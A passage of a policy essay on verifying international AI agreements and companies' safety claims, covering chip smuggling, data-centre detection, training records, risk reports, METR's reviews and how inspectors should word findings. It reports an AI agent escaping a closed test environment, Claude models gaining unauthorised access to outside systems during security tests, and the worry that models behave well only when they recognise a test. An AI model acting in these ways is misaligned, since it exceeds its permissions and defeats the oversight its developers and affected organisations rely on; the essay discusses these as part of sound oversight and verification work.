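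The second method builds on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS warned that the data were probably unreliable.

China would not necessarily hide smuggled chips from an agreement, since Epoch notes that selling them is legal inside China. But the chips passed through dozens of dealers, so the government may not know where they are. Like Syria's new government, it could submit an incomplete list without intending to deceive anyone.

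Epoch also describes something close to a real chip balance. According to press reports it quotes, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's check of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000, more than a third of the imports, is too big to be a counting error. But it does not show where the processors went, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

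Inspectors can also check a declaration against customs records, because the exporting and importing governments each record the same shipment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch considers this consistent with large-scale smuggling. Trade figures can disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit, and dollar values are a poor guide to the number of chips. But a mismatch this large gives inspectors a lead on whose records to request, which UNMOVIC often lacked.

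### What satellites can see

Koopmanschap and Barten think that finding hidden data centres is the part of verification most likely to fail. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 would fit in a 12-metre container. In one test they cite, a program analysing satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed four smaller ones, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts.

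Electricity records have the same weakness. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, few enough to examine one by one. Perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a small data centre. Inspectors would also need the local power company to cooperate.

All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to see more.

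How much this matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Some proposals limit the number of calculations in a training run. Koopmanschap and Barten list four with strict limits, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The table shows roughly how many H100 chips a state would need to break such a limit in 100 days, assuming each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about 40 per cent of its top speed.

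| Limit on a training run | H100s needed | Power used | Could satellites find it if nobody hid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ calculations | about 290 | 0.3 megawatts | No |
| 10²⁵ calculations | about 2,900 | 3 megawatts | Probably not |
| 10²⁷ calculations | about 290,000 | 290 megawatts | Yes |

The 20,000 chips missing from the chip balance could exceed the lowest limit in about a day and a half, but would take about four years to exceed the highest. A fairly large gap in the accounts is therefore tolerable if the agreement sets a high limit, but a low limit requires a nearly perfect list.

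The inspectors' job gets harder over time. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, so the limit would have to fall to keep forbidding the same abilities. The number of chips is also growing fast. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months. As the total grows, a 2 per cent error in it leaves more chips unaccounted for.

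### Inside a listed data centre

On-site inspection is the obvious way to check that a data centre holds what its owner declared. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that American prosecutors charged three people at the server maker Super Micro with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of servers to China. They allegedly used fake equipment to mislead an American inspector. If that is true, inspectors need to confirm that the machines are genuine as well as count them.

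Inspections can test whether a declaration is complete within a site. Baker and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA's practice of checking a building's design during construction, so that nobody can add a hidden room. Elsewhere, inspectors need a reason to choose one building over another, and the OPCW usually lacked one in Syria.

Training records raise a similar problem. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that developers keep records of a training run and that inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of it to see whether they get roughly the same result. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to forge records that pass, so inspectors would need further tests. Even a perfect match would confirm only the run that the developer chose to declare.

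To look for other runs, inspectors could estimate from power meters how much work the chips had done and subtract the declared work. Suppose a data centre runs 20,000 chips for 100 days, or 48 million chip-hours, and the estimate is accurate to within 5 per cent. An undeclared job of 2.4 million chip-hours, equal to 1,000 chips working the whole time, could then go undetected. Across the 960,000 located chips in the earlier balance, the same error would equal the work of 48,000 chips, more than twice the number missing. Finding every missing chip would therefore achieve little unless inspectors could also measure what the known chips were doing.

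Chips that kept their own secure logs would allow a more exact account. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current chips could withstand a determined state. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Devices attached to existing chips would avoid that expense, but engineers still have to develop and test many of them. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify whether data centres follow rules about what they compute, but that a few years of serious work could probably change this.

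These records would contain valuable secrets, including the models themselves. Harack and colleagues propose that rival states jointly build a data centre whose computers would compare the records with the rules and release only the result. This resembles the missile sensor in the 1987 treaty and would ease the problem of inspectors learning too much, which Coe and Vaynman describe. It would help less with finding unlisted chips, because armed forces may not want anyone to know where their chips are.

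### People who know

Hussein Kamel's defection did more to expose Iraq's undeclared weapons work than most inspections, and people may again be the best source on what an AI declaration omits. Baker and colleagues recommend regular private meetings between inspectors and staff, along with protection and possibly rewards for whistleblowers. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and compare their answers, and governments could use their own intelligence agencies.

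Large AI projects have involved many potential witnesses. Google's paper on its first Gemini models lists 1,254 contributors, and OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287. But a cheating state could use a small, trusted group, and AI systems are taking over a growing share of the work. Tips can also be wrong, as Curveball's were. Inspectors should treat a tip as a lead and check it against chip records or power data.

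Several checks together are much stronger than one only if they do not tend to miss the same things, as is also true of repeated inspections. Baker and colleagues describe their six kinds of evidence as largely independent. That seems fair for a power meter and a whistleblower, but less so when the aim is to find hidden data centres, because meters and network monitors work only on chips that inspectors have already found.

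### How AI differs from chemical weapons

A trained AI model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy. Inspectors who watch a company delete a model know only that one copy is gone, whereas watching Iraq blow up a missile would have shown them that the missile itself was gone. Deletion also leaves no physical remains like the bomb fragments at Al Aziziyah, which supported part of Iraq's story. Inspectors can't work out how many copies remain by subtracting those deleted from those made, because making another takes no factory and almost no material.

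Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show that nobody has copied a set of data. Their best remedy is to control the data from the start, in a data centre from which none can leave without the inspectors noticing. One way is to cut the building off from all outside networks. This could work for a future model, but it cannot recover a copy that left before the controls were in place.

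Counting chips limits what someone can do with a secret copy of a model, because serving millions of users takes a lot of hardware. But Baker and colleagues caution that a leading model may be dangerous even on a small number of chips, and that most of their checks could miss so few.

Chips also differ from shells in that their user can be in another country. A government could correctly list every chip on its territory and still omit most of the computing power it uses, if it rents that power abroad. Epoch's April 2026 smuggling figures exclude such rentals, which American export rules generally allowed at the time. Chips can also pass through a long chain of owners. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into US-based, Chinese-owned companies, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips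 to companies in Southeast Asia. To find out who was using the chips, inspectors would need customer records from the data centres, including data centres in countries outside the agreement.

Finally, most uses of AI chips are lawful. In this respect chips are closer to chlorine or Iraq's growth media than to a sarin bomb, which is a banned weapon wherever inspectors find it. The owner of an undeclared chip would have broken the duty to declare it, but not necessarily the limit on training, since the chip may be used for weather forecasting. Chips may also keep less evidence of past use. The soil at Iraq's VX dump still held a breakdown product years later, but a chip that nobody has set up to keep a log may show no sign of a training run that ended last month.

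## Who should bear the burden of proof about AI, and what may a clean report say?

No treaty limits AI yet, but several American laws and proposals already imply different answers about who should bear the burden of proof when nobody can tell whether a model is safe.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, would put the burden of proof on developers. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, they argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before it passed each limit. If it could not show this, it would have to stop at that limit, even if its next model were harmless.

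Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would put more of the burden on the government. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

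State laws mostly require large developers to disclose things. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describe the main duties:

| Rule or proposal | Who has to do what | If nobody knows whether a model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Developers show adequate safeguards before passing a limit | The developer waits |
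| Anthropic's draft bill | The government shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | The government cannot block the model |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers publish a safety framework and report incidents within 15 days | These duties do not stop a release |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | These duties do not stop a release |
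| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | These duties do not stop a release |

The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. That is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, so the fine alone gives a company little reason to report something embarrassing.

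Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have much the same difficulty as the countries that wanted to punish Syria, because the other side would hold most of the evidence. The word "imminent" makes the government's task harder still. If a fairly harmless model were helping its developer build a far more dangerous successor, a court might decide that the risk was not imminent until the successor existed.

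But there are good reasons to make a government prove its case. Blocking a model harms the people who use it, and officials could block one to punish a company they dislike. A developer may also be unable to prove that its safeguards are adequate, because nobody has settled how to measure adequacy.

But delaying a model does much less harm than a war, so it should require less proof. If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as harmful as delaying a safe model, delay looks better once the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1 per cent. A court looking for imminent danger would presumably want a far higher probability. It therefore seems reasonable to make developers show their safeguards before they pass a limit, and to ask the government for stronger evidence before it withdraws a model that millions already rely on.

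Altman and Brockman's proposal would need much more detail before it could work this way. Constantin notes that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That fairly describes its present legal force, although a rule requiring a company to stop unless it can show adequate safeguards would be a real limit if somebody enforced it.

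OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If he is right, a developer could report scores within a limit while its models became much more capable than the limit was meant to allow.

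OpenAI also says that it paused training of its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". A company that pauses alone may lose ground to its competitors. This is an argument for making the rules binding on everyone, which OpenAI supports. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls for a federal law and says developers should have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and demonstrate effective safeguards. He would apply such a law only to the few laboratories building the most capable systems.

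### A developer's case for its own models

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) serves some of the same purposes as a declaration. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) is a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough to use.

One of the section's eight numbered claims is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Reviewers can test this by examining each known problem, much as inspectors test whether a weapons list is accurate. Another claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely. This is like claiming that a list is complete, and Anthropic supports it partly with experience of earlier models and partly with its own test results.

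Anthropic lists several reasons why it could be wrong. Models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, or may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would pass, just as a state could pass an inspection by clearing its bunkers after a tip-off.

Anthropic had published a trial version of such a report a year earlier. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for misalignment to "low".

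METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August section. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

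A low risk does not show that the safeguards work, but many readers would conclude that they do if a news story truthfully said that independent reviewers had agreed the risk was low. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is seriously misaligned, a 1 per cent chance that such a model is able to cause a catastrophe, and a 50 per cent chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. The overall risk is then 0.05 per cent. If the next model is more capable, and the 1 per cent chance becomes 20 per cent, the risk rises to 1 per cent even though the safeguards are exactly as good as before.

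Nobody has shown that METR's reviewers were wrong about the July models, so their finding is not a case of false reassurance like Syria's in 2014. It could become one if people remember the word "low" and forget the reason for it. A finding that depends on a model's limited abilities should expire when a more capable model arrives, and reviewers could state that condition in the same sentence as the rating.

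The reviewers disclosed that they had read only Anthropic's internal version of the document, and they called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it removed nothing.

### Evidence that only the reviewers saw

METR had much wider access for its next assessment but could publish much less of what it saw. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research.

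In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a higher figure considered plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement was consistent with that number, but "roughly two" would have told readers more.

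METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had based this conclusion on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

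Anthropic says it redacted confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two broader reasons for secrecy. Some safety information could help people misuse the models, and details of the company's computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore offers evaluators deep access and has them publish their conclusions, with whatever evidence they can share.

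These are serious reasons. If the evidence that AI is speeding up research includes the methods behind the speed-up, publishing it could accelerate the race people are worried about. South Africa had a similar reason for destroying its bomb drawings. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's profits, and an outsider cannot tell how much of the missing evidence was dangerous to publish and how much was only commercially valuable.

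METR had negotiated the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted parts. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is only a partial remedy. Readers know where the gaps are, but they cannot check METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second team with the same access could check that judgement without publishing any secrets, though more people would then know them.

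Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those companies' employees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, and a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

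METR's record counts against part of this criticism. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, and in November it disputed the company's account again. An evaluator friendly to Anthropic would probably have avoided both disputes. The objection about authority is harder to answer without a law. Illinois's audits might help from 2028 if auditors can see what METR saw and companies can't choose a lenient auditor.

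In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that it is too early to talk of verifying companies' safety claims, because they are "far too high-level and imprecise" to confirm or refute. She wants companies and evaluators to publish much more of the underlying evidence, so that outside scientists need only trust that the evaluators are not lying and can judge the rest for themselves. This would also expose evaluators who do poor work. She accepts that redactions make full openness impossible.

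Her point affects what an agreement should cover first. A state can declare how many advanced chips it has, and inspectors can count them. "Adequate safeguards" is much vaguer, and the Security Council's "key remaining disarmament tasks" showed that a standard is of little use if nobody defines it. An agreement could therefore put the burden of proof on states for chips and training runs straight away, and extend it to safeguards as researchers learn to measure them.

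### Keeping records and destroying things

Iraq's experience suggests that an agreement should require states and companies to keep records from the start. Shavit proposed this for training runs, and Baker and colleagues build on the idea. Saving a log during a training run is much easier than reconstructing the run years later.

Anthropic was able to find a security incident seven months after it happened only because it had transcripts of its tests. On 30 July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR,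 staff found more tests with internet access, including one from January that contained a fourth incident.

Keeping every record takes up storage and creates risks, because logs of ordinary use contain customers' private conversations and a thief who stole detailed training records could learn how to build a similar model. The company could reduce these risks by keeping the records itself and, on the day each one is made, giving inspectors only its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors who later had reason to open the file could then tell whether somebody had rewritten it, but not whether it was accurate to begin with or whether the company had left other files out.

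A second rule would be to destroy things only in front of witnesses. For chips, this follows from Baker and colleagues' plan to track each one until its destruction. Data centres scrap broken chips all the time and cannot wait for an inspector each time. They could instead store them for inspectors to count a few times a year, which would take up some warehouse space.

The rule works badly for trained models, because a witness to a deletion can't tell whether other copies exist. It could also be dangerous if a company needed to delete a model quickly to stop thieves from taking it. An agreement could allow deletion without a witness in an emergency if the company kept its logs and reported the deletion at once. A cheat might invent emergencies, so inspectors should look more closely at a company that reports them repeatedly.

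### Letting people correct a false declaration

Anthropic's fourth incident was also a late correction. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports another in the company's August *Risk Report*. Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous content, and revised an earlier risk rating as a result. An agreement should encourage companies and governments to make such corrections. Iraq's leaders rarely did, partly because they expected to suffer for it.

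The incentive is easy to work out. Suppose a company finds a mistake in its declaration. If it stays quiet, there is a probability *q* that somebody else discovers the mistake, and the company then pays a fine *F*. If it confesses, it pays *f*. Considering only the fines, it will confess if

*f* < *q* × *F*

If a violator has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered and fined $1 million, the penalty for confessing has to be below $100,000, which is the expected fine for staying silent. If the chance is only 1 per cent, the penalty has to be below $10,000. So where inspectors are unlikely to discover violations, an agreement has to waive nearly all of the fine to get honest corrections.

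If corrections are forgiven, a state risks little by making a false first declaration. It could declare half its chips, wait to see what inspectors found, and "correct" the rest one item at a time, as Iraq did until 1995. An amnesty should therefore cover only corrections that arrive before inspectors have asked about the matter, and only the false declaration itself. If the state had used the undeclared chips for a forbidden training run, it would still face a penalty for the run, though perhaps a lighter one. Some states would then stay silent about their worst violations, but a complete amnesty would let them break the agreement and escape any penalty by confessing afterwards.

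Reporting deadlines can undermine such a rule. If a 72-hour limit starts when an incident happens, a company that discovers an old incident is already in breach and may prefer to say nothing. The limit should start when the company discovers the incident, although the company will then have to prove when that was. Bad publicity, which no formal amnesty can prevent, may discourage disclosure more than the fine does.

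### How to word a clean report

The OPCW usually wrote "declared" when it described the destruction of Syria's chemicals, but politicians dropped the word. An AI inspectorate could make such omissions harder by issuing separate findings on whether a declaration was accurate and whether it was complete. The closest AI precedent so far is Anthropic's separation of known from unknown misalignment.

The drawback is that inspectors will almost never be able to confirm that a declaration is complete. An honest state might see "completeness not established" beside its name every year, and its rivals would quote the phrase as Powell quoted Iraq's unanswered questions. Inspectors can reduce this harm by describing how thoroughly they searched, so another rule is that they should state in each report what their search would have missed.

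Anthropic, for example, widened its search for incidents to about 481 million transcripts after finding the fourth one. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. The other 98 per cent of the transcripts went through only the first scan, so the search would have missed an incident that left none of the signs that scan looked for.

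Finding the four known incidents again is some evidence that the method works, but not much. A method that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. The company also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search. A better test would be to have another team plant fake incidents and then publish how many the search found.

Inspectors could test a search for data centres in the same way, using buildings whose contents another team already knew. A clean report might then read as follows, with invented figures:

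*Inspectors visited all 41 declared data centres and found the declared chips. They also searched for undeclared data centres and found none. In tests, the same method found 18 of 20 sites using more than 10 megawatts, and 3 of 20 sites using less than 3 megawatts.*

A minister could still claim that the inspectors had cleared the country, but a journalist would only need to read the last sentence to see that they could have missed small sites.

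The main objection is that a cheat could also learn from the last sentence to build small. Inspectors could give the exact figures only to member governments, but a government planning to cheat would probably be one of them. They could instead publish a rough figure and keep the method secret. Some loss of secrecy seems worth accepting, because a determined state can work out roughly what satellites can detect, but the public usually can't.

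### What to do about doubt that remains

Whatever the wording, some doubt will be left over, and governments should agree on the response before anybody is under suspicion. Lehane wants common standards for when AI development should slow or stop, and Altman and Brockman's successive limits are a simple version of the idea. An agreement about chips could have several steps:

| What inspectors find | Response |
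|---|---|
| A gap within the margin of error | The state supplies more records |
| A larger gap, with access to people and sites | More inspections, and no increase in the state's computing limit until it explains the gap |
| Refusal of access that the state had promised | A pause in its largest training runs |
| Evidence of a forbidden training run | Sanctions |

If the margin is two standard errors, the 20,000 chips missing from the invented chip balance would fall in the first row. They would move to the second row if better factory records reduced the error and the chips were still missing.

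Honest states will sometimes set off these responses. With a margin of two standard errors, chance alone produces a larger shortfall in about 2.3 per cent of honest accounts. Inspectors who audited ten honest states four times a year should expect about one false alarm a year. The response to a shortfall therefore has to be mild enough for an innocent state to bear, and harsher steps should require other evidence as well.

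A written scale also lets a cheat weigh the consequences of each step. A state might decide that refusing access and accepting a pause would hurt it less than letting inspectors find a hidden cluster, especially if it could keep training on the cluster during the pause. Governments could keep the right to respond more strongly in exceptional cases, but every exception makes the scale less predictable.

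They would also have to decide who moves a state from one step to the next. A government with a veto could block penalties, as Russia did for Syria, or keep them in place, as the United States could for Iraq. Deciding by a large majority would avoid both problems, but the United States and China may refuse to join an agreement where other countries could outvote them.

The scale should cover relief as well as punishment. A state that explains a gap, or gives inspectors everything they reasonably ask for, should know in advance which restriction will end and when.
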